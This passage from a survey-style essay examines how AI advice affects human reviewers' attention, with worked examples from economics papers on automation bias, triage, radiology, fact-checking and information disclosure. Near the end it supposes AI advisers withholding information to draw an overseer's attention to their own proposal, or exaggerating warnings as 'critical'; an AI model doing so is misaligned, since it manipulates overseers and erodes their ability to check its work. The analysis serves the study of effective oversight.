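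This result is theoretical and includes no data from people. It doesn't contradict the maze experiments, because there people could settle the question by checking the drawn route. If an overseer reads that an AI rejected a supplier because of late deliveries, she may find the reason plausible without looking at the delivery records, so the explanation makes it easier to agree with the AI but not to check its decision.

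### Time pressure

A hurried overseer should read less and follow the recommendation more. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

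In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in every other shift. When participants saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, the timers cut their average time per alien from 48 to 39 seconds. They followed inferior or wrong recommendations 56% of the time with the timers and 51% without, a difference that chance could explain. The second experiment gave 316 people a single 20-minute block, with timers for only some of them. Among people who saw the recommendation first, those with timers followed inferior or wrong recommendations significantly more often.

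The theory implies this direction, but the timers did not make time scarcer. Everyone in the second experiment had the same 20 minutes, and nothing happened when the 60 seconds recommended for each alien ran out. If participants were only weighing minutes against correct answers, the timers should have made no difference. They may have taken the 60 seconds as an instruction, or seeing a countdown may have made it harder to think. In the first experiment, people who had worked with the timers kept up much of their speed after the timers disappeared, which looks more like habit than a fresh calculation, unless they had learned that working faster was worthwhile.

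People who relied too much on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In the theory's terms, some people consistently find it harder to attend closely, but a stable tendency to trust machines would produce the same pattern.

### Telling inattention from bias, trust and lack of skill

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. The term doesn't specify a cause, but Mitchell and colleagues bring together several possible ones. One is anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. Another is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after a long series of permission requests. People may also trust the system too much or lack the skill to judge its work. Each possible cause implies a different remedy.

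| Main cause of missed errors | What should help most | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | Higher stakes, or checks that take less effort | A reminder to be careful |
| Anchoring | Deciding before seeing the recommendation | Higher stakes |
| Misplaced trust | Accurate figures for the AI's error rate | Higher stakes, if she feels sure the AI is right |
| Approval fatigue | Rest, or fewer requests | More information about each request |
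| Lack of skill | Training, or a more expert reviewer | Higher stakes or more time |

The most direct way to test whether overreliance is a choice about effort is to raise the stakes. In their fourth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents. Higher pay would not have changed the behavior of people who were certain that the AI was right or who could not solve the mazes, so at least some of the overreliance came from a choice about effort.

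The size of the response fits the rational inattention model less well. In the researchers' statistical models, the estimated effect was 0.93 for the larger bonus and 2.47 for drawing the route, so making the output easier to check seems to have helped more than making the bonus 50 times as large. If each unit of attention took the same effort, the larger bonus should have had an enormous effect. The rational inattention model therefore fails here much as it did with the students who counted coloured balls.

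The evidence on anchoring is ambiguous. In the second alien experiment, people under time pressure followed bad recommendations more often when they saw them before deciding than after. Anchoring could explain this, but so could inattention, because someone who has already worked out an answer can no longer save effort by copying the AI. A researcher could separate the two by offering people who see the recommendation first a larger reward for correct answers. If the difference then disappeared, inattention would be the likelier cause.

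Skill clearly mattered in the coding experiment. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Rational inattention can account for this if paying attention takes beginners more effort. But beginners who knew how little their checks could reveal should have been less confident than experts, and Dissanayake and colleagues report that the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. They seem to have misjudged what their checks had established, which is closer to misplaced trust than to rational inattention.

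Dhanorkar and colleagues describe something similar among professionals. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when they did not know a software library. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". This developer lacked the knowledge that would have made the review useful.

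Lack of skill and inattention may also reinforce each other. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who let a system do the work gradually lose the abilities they need to supervise it. If so, each proposal an overseer approves without reading makes the next one a little harder to check. The standard model leaves out this effect because it takes the effort attention requires of her as given.

Because nobody can directly observe how much effort attention takes, rational inattention can explain almost any single missed defect after the fact. The Caplin–Dean conditions are stricter, but the coding experiment had only six tasks per person, too few to test them. A company with a steady flow of proposals could run a better test by marking a random half of them as counting ten times as much in its reviewers' evaluations, then establishing later which proposals in both halves were defective. If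 the reviewers caught more defects in the marked half, some of their earlier misses came from choosing to put in less effort. If only the experienced reviewers improved, the others would probably need training more than incentives.

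## When AI advice improves a decision and when it makes it worse

An overseer who reads less because an AI has advised her may still decide as well or better, since she may learn more from the advice than she would have from the reading. Economists have worked out when she decides worse in a simplified case, where the advice is honest, she absorbs it without effort, and she knows how reliable it is. After receiving the advice, she chooses how much more to find out for herself, and then she acts.

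### An AI that catches half of the defects

Boyacı and colleagues study this case with two states and two actions. The machine assesses part of the evidence without error but may miss the rest. For an overseer, the machine could be an automated test that every sound proposal passes and some defective ones fail. A failure proves that the proposal is defective. If the proposal passes, it is more likely to be sound, and the overseer then decides how closely to read it.

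Suppose half of 1,000 proposals are defective and the test catches 250 of those 500. A correct verdict is worth 1 and λ is 1 per nat, so the overseer is more hurried than in most of the earlier examples.

| Per 1,000 proposals | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 731 | 798 |
| Defective proposals approved | 134 | 174 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 134 | 28 |
| Information she absorbs per proposal | 0.11 nats | 0.04 nats |

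*Calculated from the formulas in Boyacı and colleagues.*

She makes fewer mistakes overall. But although the test stops half of the defective proposals by itself, more of them get through than before.

In this model, an overseer who reads at all stops when she is 73% sure of either verdict. Each approval therefore has a 27% chance of being a defect, with or without the test. But the test makes her approve more often. Two thirds of the proposals that pass it are sound, so she starts out leaning towards approval and needs little reading to reach 73%. She approves 645 proposals instead of 500, and 27% of those 645, or 174, are defective.

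Boyacı and colleagues prove that machine input of this kind never lowers overall accuracy. When the decision maker's starting belief that a proposal is sound lies between 27% and 73%, her accuracy is 73%. Outside that range, she doesn't read the proposal, and her accuracy is the probability of the more likely state. A graph of her accuracy against her starting belief falls, stays flat, and then rises. This curve is convex, which means a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. The test replaces her belief of 50% with 0% for a quarter of the proposals and 67% for the rest. Her accuracy is 100% on the first group and 73% on the second, and because the curve is convex, the average can't be lower than her accuracy without the test.

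Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose the overseer does too. If the company loses more than about 2.7 times as much by approving a defective proposal as by rejecting a sound one, the test in this example makes the overseer more accurate but leaves the company worse off. In the earlier example with payoffs in dollars, the ratio was five to one.

### When advice makes a hurried person work harder

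Advice can also make her put in more effort. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are defective, and an AI can prove that 600 of the 800 sound ones are sound. This is the same model with the two states exchanged. Half of the remaining 400 proposals are defective.

Without the AI, an overseer with λ = 1 would approve all 1,000 proposals unread, because a 20% defect rate is too low to make reading worthwhile for her. With the AI, she approves the 600 proven proposals and starts to read the other 400, where a guess would be right only half the time. She catches 146 of the 200 defects and wrongly rejects 54 sound proposals, and her accuracy rises from 80% to 89%.

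An overseer with λ = 0.4 would read the proposals even without the proofs. The proofs let her concentrate on the 400 uncertain ones, so the information she absorbs falls from 0.23 to 0.17 nats per proposal, averaged over all 1,000. In this example, the AI saves work for an overseer with time to spare, but adds work if her time is scarce enough that λ exceeds about 0.51.

Boyacı and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Accurate machine input raises effort when people are most constrained, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. A manager who introduces an AI to relieve overworked staff may find them spending longer on each batch. In the model, the extra time is a good sign because the staff were previously guessing.

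### The condition for harmless advice

The examples so far have two states and equal rewards for correct verdicts. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Kexin Chen, Tao Lin and Jianwei Huang allow any finite number of states and actions, any payoffs, and any posterior-separable cost with a fixed measure of uncertainty. They ask when advice can lower gross utility, which is the payoff from the final action before subtracting the cost of attention.

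Let q be a person's belief when she starts to investigate, and let V(q) be the gross utility she ends up with if she then investigates as much as suits her. Chen and colleagues call V the continuation gross value. Each possible piece of advice y moves her from her prior to a new belief q(y), so the advice changes her gross utility by

Σ P(y) V(q(y)) − V(prior)

The new beliefs average to her prior. If V is convex, advice therefore can't lower her gross utility on average, for the reason given above for accuracy. If V is not convex, there are two beliefs at which the average of V is lower than V at the belief between them. If her prior is the belief in between, advice that moves her to one or the other lowers her gross utility on average. Convexity is therefore exactly the condition under which no advice can do harm at any prior.

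With two states, V is always convex. If she could not investigate, she would take the action with the highest expected payoff at her current belief. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in that belief, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. Where investigating is worthwhile, she ends up at one of two beliefs, one on each side of her starting belief, so V follows the straight line joining the payoffs at those two beliefs. Replacing part of a convex curve with a straight line between two of its points leaves it convex.

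This guarantee holds even when payoffs are unequal, provided the result is judged by the overseer's own payoffs. It is also consistent with the earlier example, in which an AI halved its defect rate and more defects got through. That AI changed the set of proposals the overseer received, whereas advice helps her sort the same set.

Few real reviews have only two states. A proposal might be sound, slightly defective or dangerous, and if these call for different amounts of care, the review has three states even though the reviewer can only approve or reject. Advice can then redirect her attention from one distinction to another, and V may no longer be convex.

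### A warning that stops further tests

Chen and colleagues give an invented medical example. Of every 1,000 patients, 300 are at low risk and would benefit slightly from a treatment, 600 have a condition that makes it harmful, and 100 are severely ill and would benefit greatly. Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The clinician can order tests before deciding, and each nat of attention reduces her payoff by 1.

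Without an AI, a doctor tests her patients and treats most of the severely ill ones, under half of the low-risk ones and almost none of those the treatment would harm. An AI then identifies the severely ill patients for her, free and with certainty.

| Patients | Number | Payoff from treating one | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by the treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
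| Severely ill | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

*Calculated from the treatment probabilities in Chen and colleagues.*

She now treats all 100 severely ill patients, up from 86, and no longer harms anyone. But she also stops testing the other 900, because learning more about them has become worth less than the attention it takes. The earlier test for whether an unused action belongs in the plan shows this. One third of the remaining patients are at low risk and two thirds would suffer harm, so for treatment the test comes to

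(1/3) e¹ + (2/3) e⁻³ = 0.94

which is below 1. Identifying every low-risk patient would gain 0.33 for each of the 900 and cost her 0.64 in attention, and partial testing is not worthwhile either. The 133 low-risk patients whom she used to treat go without.

Gross utility falls from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient, a loss of nearly 18%. Net utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300, because she no longer loses 0.244 to the effort of attention. Before the AI arrived, the chance of finding a severely ill patient helped to justify the tests, which also identified low-risk patients. The AI now finds the severely ill patients, and finding low-risk patients is not enough by itself to justify the tests.

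The same numbers could describe an overseer who approves proposals by default. Sending one back is worth 3 if it has a dangerous defect and 1 if it has a minor one, and loses 3 in delay if it is sound. If an AI reliably flags the dangerous defects, she will approve everything else without reading it, and all the minor defects will get through. Small changes to the numbers do not remove the effect. The example shows that honest, accurate advice can lower the quality of decisions, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether real reviews have payoffs like these.

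### A routine category that draws attention away

In the other main example, the person keeps investigating but looks for something else. A triage nurse, say, sorts cases into four categories. Three are serious, each making up 12.7% of cases, and a correct classification in any of them is worth 30. The fourth is routine, makes up 62% of cases, and is worth 5 when classified correctly. The attention cost is 100 per nat, so only a glance at each case is worthwhile.

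Without advice, the nurse never uses the routine category. The nurse devotes all their attention to telling the three serious categories apart, and puts 40% of serious cases in the right one. An AI then divides the cases into two groups. The larger group contains 80% of all cases, and 70% of the cases in it are routine, compared with 30% in the smaller group.

The nurse works as before in the smaller group. In the larger group, calling a case routine has become a good guess that takes hardly any attention, so the nurse calls most cases routine and recognises only 7% of the serious ones.

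| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases classified correctly (out of 380) | 153 | 72 |
| Routine cases classified correctly (out of 620) | 0 | 480 |
| Gross utility per case | 4.594 | 4.567 |
| Cost of attention per case | 0.402 | 0.218 |
| Net utility per case | 4.192 | 4.349 |

*Case counts calculated from the model; utilities from Chen and colleagues.*

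Gross utility falls by only 0.6%, but the nurse correctly identifies fewer than half as many serious cases as before. Overall accuracy rises from 15% to 55%, so anyone who tracked it alone would conclude that the advice was a great success. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking accuracy separately for each category.

In the larger group, switching from the old plan lowers the nurse's gross utility slightly, from 3.63 to 3.59, but it saves much more in effort, because the disutility of attention falls from 0.32 to 0.09.

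For classification problems in which each correct answer has its own reward, Chen and colleagues provide a test for whether such harm is possible. Let w be the reward for a category and E = exp(w/λ). Suppose the person already uses a set of categories J, and new advice makes it just worthwhile to start using category k as well. Some advice can lower gross utility if, at a point where this can happen,

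w(k) E(k) / (E(k) − 1) < [Σ w(i) E(i) / (E(i) − 1)²] / [1 + Σ 1/(E(i) − 1)]

where the sums run over the categories in J. The left side measures what the new category adds to gross utility, and the right side measures what it takes away by drawing attention from the others. In the triage example, the left side is 102.5 and the right side 103.7. With a reward of 8 for routine cases instead of 5, the left side would be 104.1 and their arrival would do no harm.

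When all categories carry the same reward, the left side is always larger, so advice can't do harm however many categories there are. The same is true of any problem of this kind with three categories, which is why the example needs four. The treatment example needs only three states because its payoffs have a different form. The same action is right for low-risk and severely ill patients, but it is worth more for the severely ill.

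### Better advice and clearer advice

Making the AI more informative can increase these losses. If the AI in the treatment example reports on a randomly chosen half of the patients, gross utility is 0.332. If it reports on all of them, gross utility falls to 0.300. Gross utility starts to rise once the AI can identify the exact condition of some patients, instead of only whether they are severely ill. It returns to 0.364 when the AI can do this for about 21% of patients, and reaches 0.6 when it can do this for everyone.

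Chen and colleagues show that wherever harmful advice exists, there is a series of increasingly informative AIs along which gross utility first falls and then rises. A company that improves its AI in steps could therefore see its decisions get worse for a while, even though no step makes the AI less accurate.

Advice can lead a person to give up on a hard case by showing her that it is hard. In another example, she chooses between a safe option that always pays 3 and two bold options, each of which pays 6 in one extreme state, loses 12 in the opposite one and pays 1 in between. Without advice, she never takes the safe option. She investigates until she is willing to pick one of the bold ones, and her gross utility is 5.36. An AI then sorts the cases into two equal groups. In one group, the state is nearly certain. In the other, the two extremes are almost equally likely, and telling them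 apart would take so much attention that she chooses the safe option 91% of the time. Her gross utility falls to 4.42.

Making advice easier to read can also do harm. So far, the decision maker has absorbed the advice without effort. Chen and colleagues also let her choose how much of it to take in, with each nat requiring effort. If a nat of advice takes more effort to absorb than a nat from her own investigation, she ignores the advice. The advice never contains more information about the state than she must absorb to read it, so she can learn the same things with less effort from the evidence itself. In the treatment example, an AI whose messages are this hard to read leaves gross utility at 0.364. Making them effortless to read lowers it to 0.300.

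The outcome may be worst when reading the advice takes moderate effort. In another numerical example, the person then absorbs less of the advice than she would if reading it were effortless, but still enough that she stops investigating, so she learns little from either source.

These results assume that she can investigate independently and that the effort this takes stays constant. An overseer whose only evidence is the AI's own forty-page document would have no better source to turn to if that document were made harder to read.

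### Gross utility, net utility and who bears the effort

The clinician in the treatment example would want to keep the AI, since her net utility more than doubles. When the cost of attention is mutual information, Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers net utility. Whenever it lowers gross utility, the saving in attention must be at least as large as the loss. Her satisfaction with an AI is therefore no evidence that her decisions have improved. (Under some other costs, advice can lower both. Chen and colleagues construct an example with a quadratic measure of uncertainty.)

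Gross utility is the better measure for people who are affected by a decision but don't put in the effort of making it. Patients, for example, gain nothing from a clinician's lighter workload, and many rules on human oversight exist to protect people in their position. Gross utility is also easier to measure, because a hospital can count wrong treatments but can hardly observe how hard a clinician concentrated.

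Net utility still matters when the saved attention has a good use elsewhere. If λ is the shadow price of attention for a clinician with a full queue, the 0.244 she saves per patient is the value that attention would have for other patients. The saving is then nearly four times the loss of 0.064, and the hospital should welcome the tradeoff. If she goes home earlier instead, her patients are worse off with no benefit to other patients. An institution therefore needs to know what its staff do with the saved time before it can judge whether the AI helped.

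Where the loss does matter, the institution could raise the stakes for the clinician. In the treatment example, if she weighed every outcome about 26% more heavily, she would go back to testing the remaining patients, and gross utility on the original scale would return to 0.364. This is probably too optimistic, because people in experiments respond only weakly to higher rewards. The institution could also require a minimum amount of testing, or have the AI hold back its warning.

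Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations using AI advice should record what people do after receiving it, such as which tests they order, which records they open and what they verify. Final decisions alone don't show whether a clinician stopped testing because the AI had answered her question or stopped even though more tests would still have helped her patients.

### Radiologists

In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but that contextual information about the case, which the AI did not have, improved it.

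The two-state model is consistent with advice that fails to improve accuracy. On the flat part of the accuracy curve, advice changes how much a person reads but not how often she is right. If AI predictions left radiologists' beliefs on that part of the curve, they would save the radiologists effort without making them more accurate.

However, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gains to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves. To see why independence matters, suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a shadow on the scan multiplies the odds by four. The chance is now 31%. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no information. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%.

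These are mistakes in combining information, which the models above assume people don't make. The guarantee for two states depends on that assumption, so advice could still make people who combine information badly less accurate in that case. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people use advice than about how they choose what to attend to. Higher stakes or more time might not help these radiologists much. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, the best design gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

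### Fact-checkers and confident predictions

In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people checked facts online with and without an AI's predictions. They put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. They also responded too little to the predictions, more because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment than because they distrusted the AI.

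The fall in effort is consistent with rational inattention, because further checking is unlikely to change the decision after a confident prediction. But trust in machines or relief at having an answer would also reduce effort, so the finding does not show that rational inattention is the cause. The model of Boyacı and colleagues also implies that effort should rise when a machine's prediction makes a hurried person less sure than before, which excessive trust would not explain.

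Lower effort doesn't by itself show harm either. If a claim is true or false, there are only two states, and a rational fact-checker who reads less after a confident prediction will still decide at least as well on average as without it. Harm of the kind in the treatment example needs at least three states. The fact-checkers could still do worse with the advice if they check less because the AI is confident but then give its prediction too little weight. They would then learn less from the evidence without making full use of the advice.

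In Dasaratha and He's grid-counting experiment, people adjusted their effort in the wrong direction, but they had to do so before seeing the other person's guess. People may find it easier to respond sensibly to a confident AI prediction that they see before they start checking.

In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) predict how well people and an AI will do under different arrangements. Their method allows for biased beliefs and reduced effort without modelling how people decide, and they did not set out to test a particular theory of attention. For the second round, they planned to have 2,000 participants each assess eight claims in each of several information environments. This lets researchers compare the same person with and without advice, so differences in skill don't distort the result.

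The best arrangement they found lets the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's full prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing which cases to automate, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing. This seems reasonable given how attention works in the models, because easy cases can't make people less attentive if they never see them, and an uncertain prediction contains little information. For AI oversight, the arrangement's safety depends on how accurate the AI's confidence is, since nobody reviews the cases in which it is confidently wrong.

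*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts from a formal model in which a better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a worse AI may lead to better results from the person and the AI together. The paper also describes a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs.

### Umpires under machine review

In the studies above, the AI's prediction comes before the human decision. Caplin and colleagues also cite a study in which the order is reversed. *AI oversight and human mistakes* (2024), by David Almog, Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Daniel Martin, examines tennis umpires whose calls are subject to machine review.

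The review comes after the call, so it gives the umpire no information while she is deciding. In a model of rational inattention, it affects her by changing the stakes. If she dislikes being overruled in front of a crowd, a wrong call is now worse for her, and she should watch the ball more closely. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be in or out, a correct call is worth 1 and λ is 0.4. She then miscalls 7.6% of the balls that are in and 7.6% of those that are out. If the prospect of being overruled raises the stakes by 50%, her error rate falls to 2.3%.

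She might find it more embarrassing when the machine corrects a wrong "out" call, because that call stops a rally that should have continued. If the penalty she feels for a wrong "out" call rises by 50% and the penalty for a wrong "in" call stays the same, the model predicts that she will call just 2.0% of good balls out but 8.6% of bad balls in, up from 7.6%. Review would then make her more accurate overall but more prone to one kind of error, much as the free advice did in the first example, though for a different reason.

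Umpires' records are well suited to testing how experienced professionals ration attention when mistakes become more embarrassing, because cameras establish where each ball landed and the same umpire makes many similar calls. Laboratory experiments with payments of a few cents can't show this. We can learn little from these records about how an umpire would behave if the machine gave her its verdict before she made her call.

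## How a well-meaning adviser should ration information

In the treatment example, honest advice did harm because nobody had designed it for the clinician's limited attention. An adviser who expects an inattentive reader can choose what to leave out accordingly, which economists call attention management. They usually assume that the adviser cares only about the quality of the decision and doesn't bear the effort of reading. The adviser therefore maximises the reader's gross utility, while the reader maximises her utility net of that effort.

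### One issue or several

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) ask whether such an adviser should ever withhold accurate information. They prove that full disclosure is best in every problem of this kind if and only if there is just one issue, which their later paper restates as two possible states. If a proposal is either sound or defective, information can only help the overseer tell which it is, so withholding it can't improve her decision.

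With three or more states, the decision maker also chooses which distinctions to draw. She may prefer distinctions that save her effort over those that would most improve the decision, and the adviser can redirect her attention by removing some information. The theorem implies only that withholding helps in some problems with several issues. Full disclosure is still best in many others.

Courts already ration evidence. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge decides what evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors examine only some of it because doing so takes effort. In some of their examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

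### An example with three states

In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022) work out what an adviser should withhold when the state x is −1, 0 or 1, and the reader chooses a number a and loses (a − x)². Their example is a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which each answer is "false", "uncertain" or "true". An overseer might face the same problem if an AI assesses whether next month's server capacity should fall by one unit, stay the same or rise by one unit, and she can order any change in between. Assume the three states are equally likely.

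The cost of attention is κ (kappa) times the expected squared distance between her prior and her posterior. This is a posterior-separable cost, but not mutual information. She finds it worthwhile to tell two messages apart if

|a − a′| ≥ √κ ‖v − v′‖

where a and a′ are her best actions after the two messages, and ‖v − v′‖ is the distance between the beliefs they lead to. The left side measures how much the distinction changes her decision, and the right side how much attention it takes. In this example, she reads everything if the condition holds for each pair of neighbouring messages.

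Let κ be 0.6. With full disclosure, each message would make her certain of the state. Certainty of 0 and certainty of 1 are √2 apart, so the right side is 1.10. Her action would change by only 1, so she doesn't separate them. Telling −1 from 1 takes the same attention but changes her action by 2, which is worthwhile. Her best plan is therefore to learn only the direction of the change needed. She always gets the direction right when the state is −1 or 1, and assigns each 0 to a side at random. Either way, there is a one in three chance that no change is needed, so she orders a change of two thirds of a unit. Her mean squared error is 0.222, compared with 0.667 if she read nothing.

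If the AI also reports "0" in 6.7% of the cases at each extreme, and she knows this, then after a "0" there is an 88.2% chance that no change is needed and a 5.9% chance of each extreme. Her best action is still 0 because the extremes balance out. Telling "0" from "1" still changes her action by 1, but her beliefs after the two reports are closer together, so the right side falls to exactly 1.00 and reading everything becomes just worthwhile. Her only remaining errors are in the extreme cases reported as "0", and her mean squared error falls to 0.045.

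She could still choose to learn only a direction, but this shortcut is less useful than under full disclosure, where it let her rule out one extreme completely. Now some of the "0" messages she assigns to the positive side come from −1.

When the AI withholds information, she makes better decisions but is worse off by her own standards. Her net utility is 0.271 higher than if she read nothing, compared with 0.311 higher under full disclosure.

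| κ | Error with full disclosure | The adviser's best policy | Error with that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | Report everything | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.222 | Report 6.7% of each extreme as 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | Report 20.7% of each extreme as 0 | 0.138 |
| 1.2 | 0.222 | Report every 0 as a 1 | 0.167 |
| Above 2 | 0.667 | Nothing helps | 0.667 |

*Calculated for equal priors from the results in Lipnowski and colleagues.*

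Lipnowski and colleagues call the policy at 0.6 and 0.8 downplaying and the one at 1.2 exaggerating. Downplaying causes rare but large errors. When attention takes more effort, the AI would have to downplay so often that exaggerating works better, since its errors are more frequent but smaller. The sudden jump in the second column comes from the quadratic cost, which makes it best for the reader to draw each distinction either completely or not at all. Real readers would probably change more gradually.

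The model also assumes that the reader can learn only from what the adviser provides. If she could consult the original records just as easily, she would have all the options she has under full disclosure and would again learn only a direction.

### When the message takes effort to read

Lipnowski and colleagues measure the effort of learning the state of the world, which suits an AI that filters the records a person looks through. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, measure the effort of deciphering the adviser's message, which is closer to reading an AI's summary. They measure this effort as the mutual information between the message and what the reader takes from it, so random variation in the wording also uses up attention.

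In Bloedel and Segal's model, the reader either takes an action, such as approving a proposal, or does nothing. The stakes are the size of the action's value, whether positive or negative. They find that a well-meaning adviser should reveal the exact value in low-stakes cases but group intermediate- and high-stakes cases together without revealing their exact values. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* that the adviser gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the reader learn for herself.

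In an invented example of this pattern, a company reviews 1,000 proposals. Of these, 600 would each gain or lose the company $20, 200 would gain or lose $200, and 200 would gain or lose $600. Half the proposals in each group are worth approving, and attention costs $100 per nat.

| What the AI reports | Mistakes on $20 proposals | Mistakes on $200 proposals | Mistakes on $600 proposals | Average loss per proposal |
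|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value of every proposal | 270 | 24 | 0.5 | $10.50 |
| The exact value if $20 is at stake, otherwise only "approve" or "reject" | 270 | 3.6 | 3.6 | $8.30 |
| Only "approve" or "reject" | 91 | 30 | 30 | $26.10 |

*Calculated from the logit formula.*

When the overseer sees that only $200 is at stake, she reads the message carelessly and gets 12% of those proposals wrong. If the AI instead gives bare verdicts that don't distinguish $200 proposals from $600 ones, she knows that an average of $400 is at stake and gets only 1.8% wrong. But if the AI gives a bare verdict on every proposal, most verdicts concern trivial ones, and she misses or ignores 15% of the verdicts, including those on $600 proposals. This is why, as Bloedel and Segal point out, an adviser can't rely on simply telling an inattentive reader what to do.

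The middle policy increases mistakes on the most important proposals from 0.5 to 3.6. If each of those mistakes actually lost the company more than about $1,300, but the overseer still treated it as a $600 loss, the company would do better with exact values. The company should therefore be wary of using one label for both serious and catastrophic defects if its overseers underestimate the losses from catastrophic ones.

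The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the model doesn't account for the length of the advice. In the model, a one-word verdict takes as much attention as a page conveying the same verdict, but most people would read the single word. Bloedel notes that, under some other assumptions about how much attention a message takes, an adviser may gain by making the language simpler or more complex without changing what it conveys.

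The models differ on whether a more hurried reader needs a simpler message. In the server example, the AI should withhold more as κ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Bloedel and Segal, however, find that higher attention costs tend to call for more informative messages. If attention in the last example cost $300 per nat instead of $100, reporting exact values would lead to an average loss of $33.70, compared with $39.20 for the middle policy. A very hurried overseer neglects even the $200 proposals, and pooling them with the $600 ones would make her too careless about the more expensive group.

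### Readers who would use all their time anyway

The case for withholding information disappears if the reader's attention is limited by a fixed capacity rather than by the effort it takes. Bloedel and Segal (2019) show in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that full disclosure is then always best. This reader gains nothing by leaving capacity unused, so she uses all of it on whatever most improves the decision. The adviser wants the same, so withholding information would only reduce her options.

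A manager could get some idea of which limit applies by watching when people stop reading. An overseer who approves a proposal after three of her ten minutes is saving effort, and selective disclosure might help her. An overseer who is still reading when time runs out is closer to the limit of what she can take in.

A shared deadline complicates this. Suppose an overseer has one hour to review twenty proposals, each from a different AI. To each AI, she looks like a reader who could give more attention but would have to give something up, because time spent on its proposal leaves less for the others. By withholding information, an AI might get her to read its own proposal more carefully and the other nineteen less carefully. An adviser responsible for all twenty should disclose everything, by the same argument as for a single reader who is already giving all the attention she can.

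The result for fixed capacity also assumes that she can ignore surplus information without effort. She can't do this with a forty-page document, because she has to search it for the parts she needs. An adviser should therefore arrange the material so that she can go straight to those parts, even if she is already using all her capacity.

### Why even a friendly adviser exaggerates

Both models assume commitment, meaning that the adviser fixes a reporting rule before seeing the case and then follows it. Without commitment, even an adviser who shares the reader's aims has a reason to exaggerate. In the example with dollar values, an AI that finds a $20 loss has a reason to report a $600 loss, because this can get the overseer to take proper care and the effort is hers, not the AI's. But she will come to expect this, and reports of $600 will stop meaning much.

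Bloedel and Segal find that such an adviser can at most convey whether the value is positive or negative. In the example, the adviser can then give only the verdict, and the average loss is $26.10 instead of $8.30. An AI that can label any warning "critical" might similarly overuse the label until overseers ignore it. A company could prevent this by defining in advance what counts as critical and auditing a sample of the labels.

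### Advising only when it helps

An adviser can also decide case by case whether to give advice at all. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, study a system that may show a person extra information, such as an AI's prediction, in only a limited share of cases. For each case, the value of showing it is

expected loss without the information − expected loss with it

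Showing people information can have negative value, because it may confuse them or make them rely on it too much. The best rule is to show the information in the cases where its value is highest, up to the permitted share of cases, and never where its value is negative.

Nobody can observe this value directly, because the same person can't make the same decision both with and without the information. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore estimate it from cases that different people judged under each condition. They also limit how much damage bad estimates can do. Let B be the share of cases in which the system shows the information, e the typical (root-mean-square) error in its estimates, and t the smallest estimated benefit at which it shows anything. Compared with never showing the information, the expected loss can rise by at most

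√B × e − t × B

Showing a prediction only when its expected benefit is large helps protect people from a system that misjudges when it can help. Suppose the system shows its prediction in a quarter of cases and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points. If it shows the prediction whenever it expects any benefit, it could raise people's error rate by up to 5 percentage points. If it requires an expected benefit of at least 20 points, and a quarter of cases still qualify, the maximum increase falls to zero.

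In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues compared this rule with letting people request the information themselves. People did at least as well under the rule, but its advantage varied between tasks. One possible reason, suggested by a further comparison, is that people follow advice less when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

The method assumes that a person's decision depends only on what she sees in the case at hand. An overseer who has noticed that the AI speaks up only when it expects to help may take its silence as reassurance and read less. The estimates will miss this effect unless the people who supplied the data had noticed the same pattern. Advice may also affect what she learns over time. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites a 2025 model by Noti and co-authors in which the best schedule for revealing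 information balances accuracy now against how much the person learns for later decisions.

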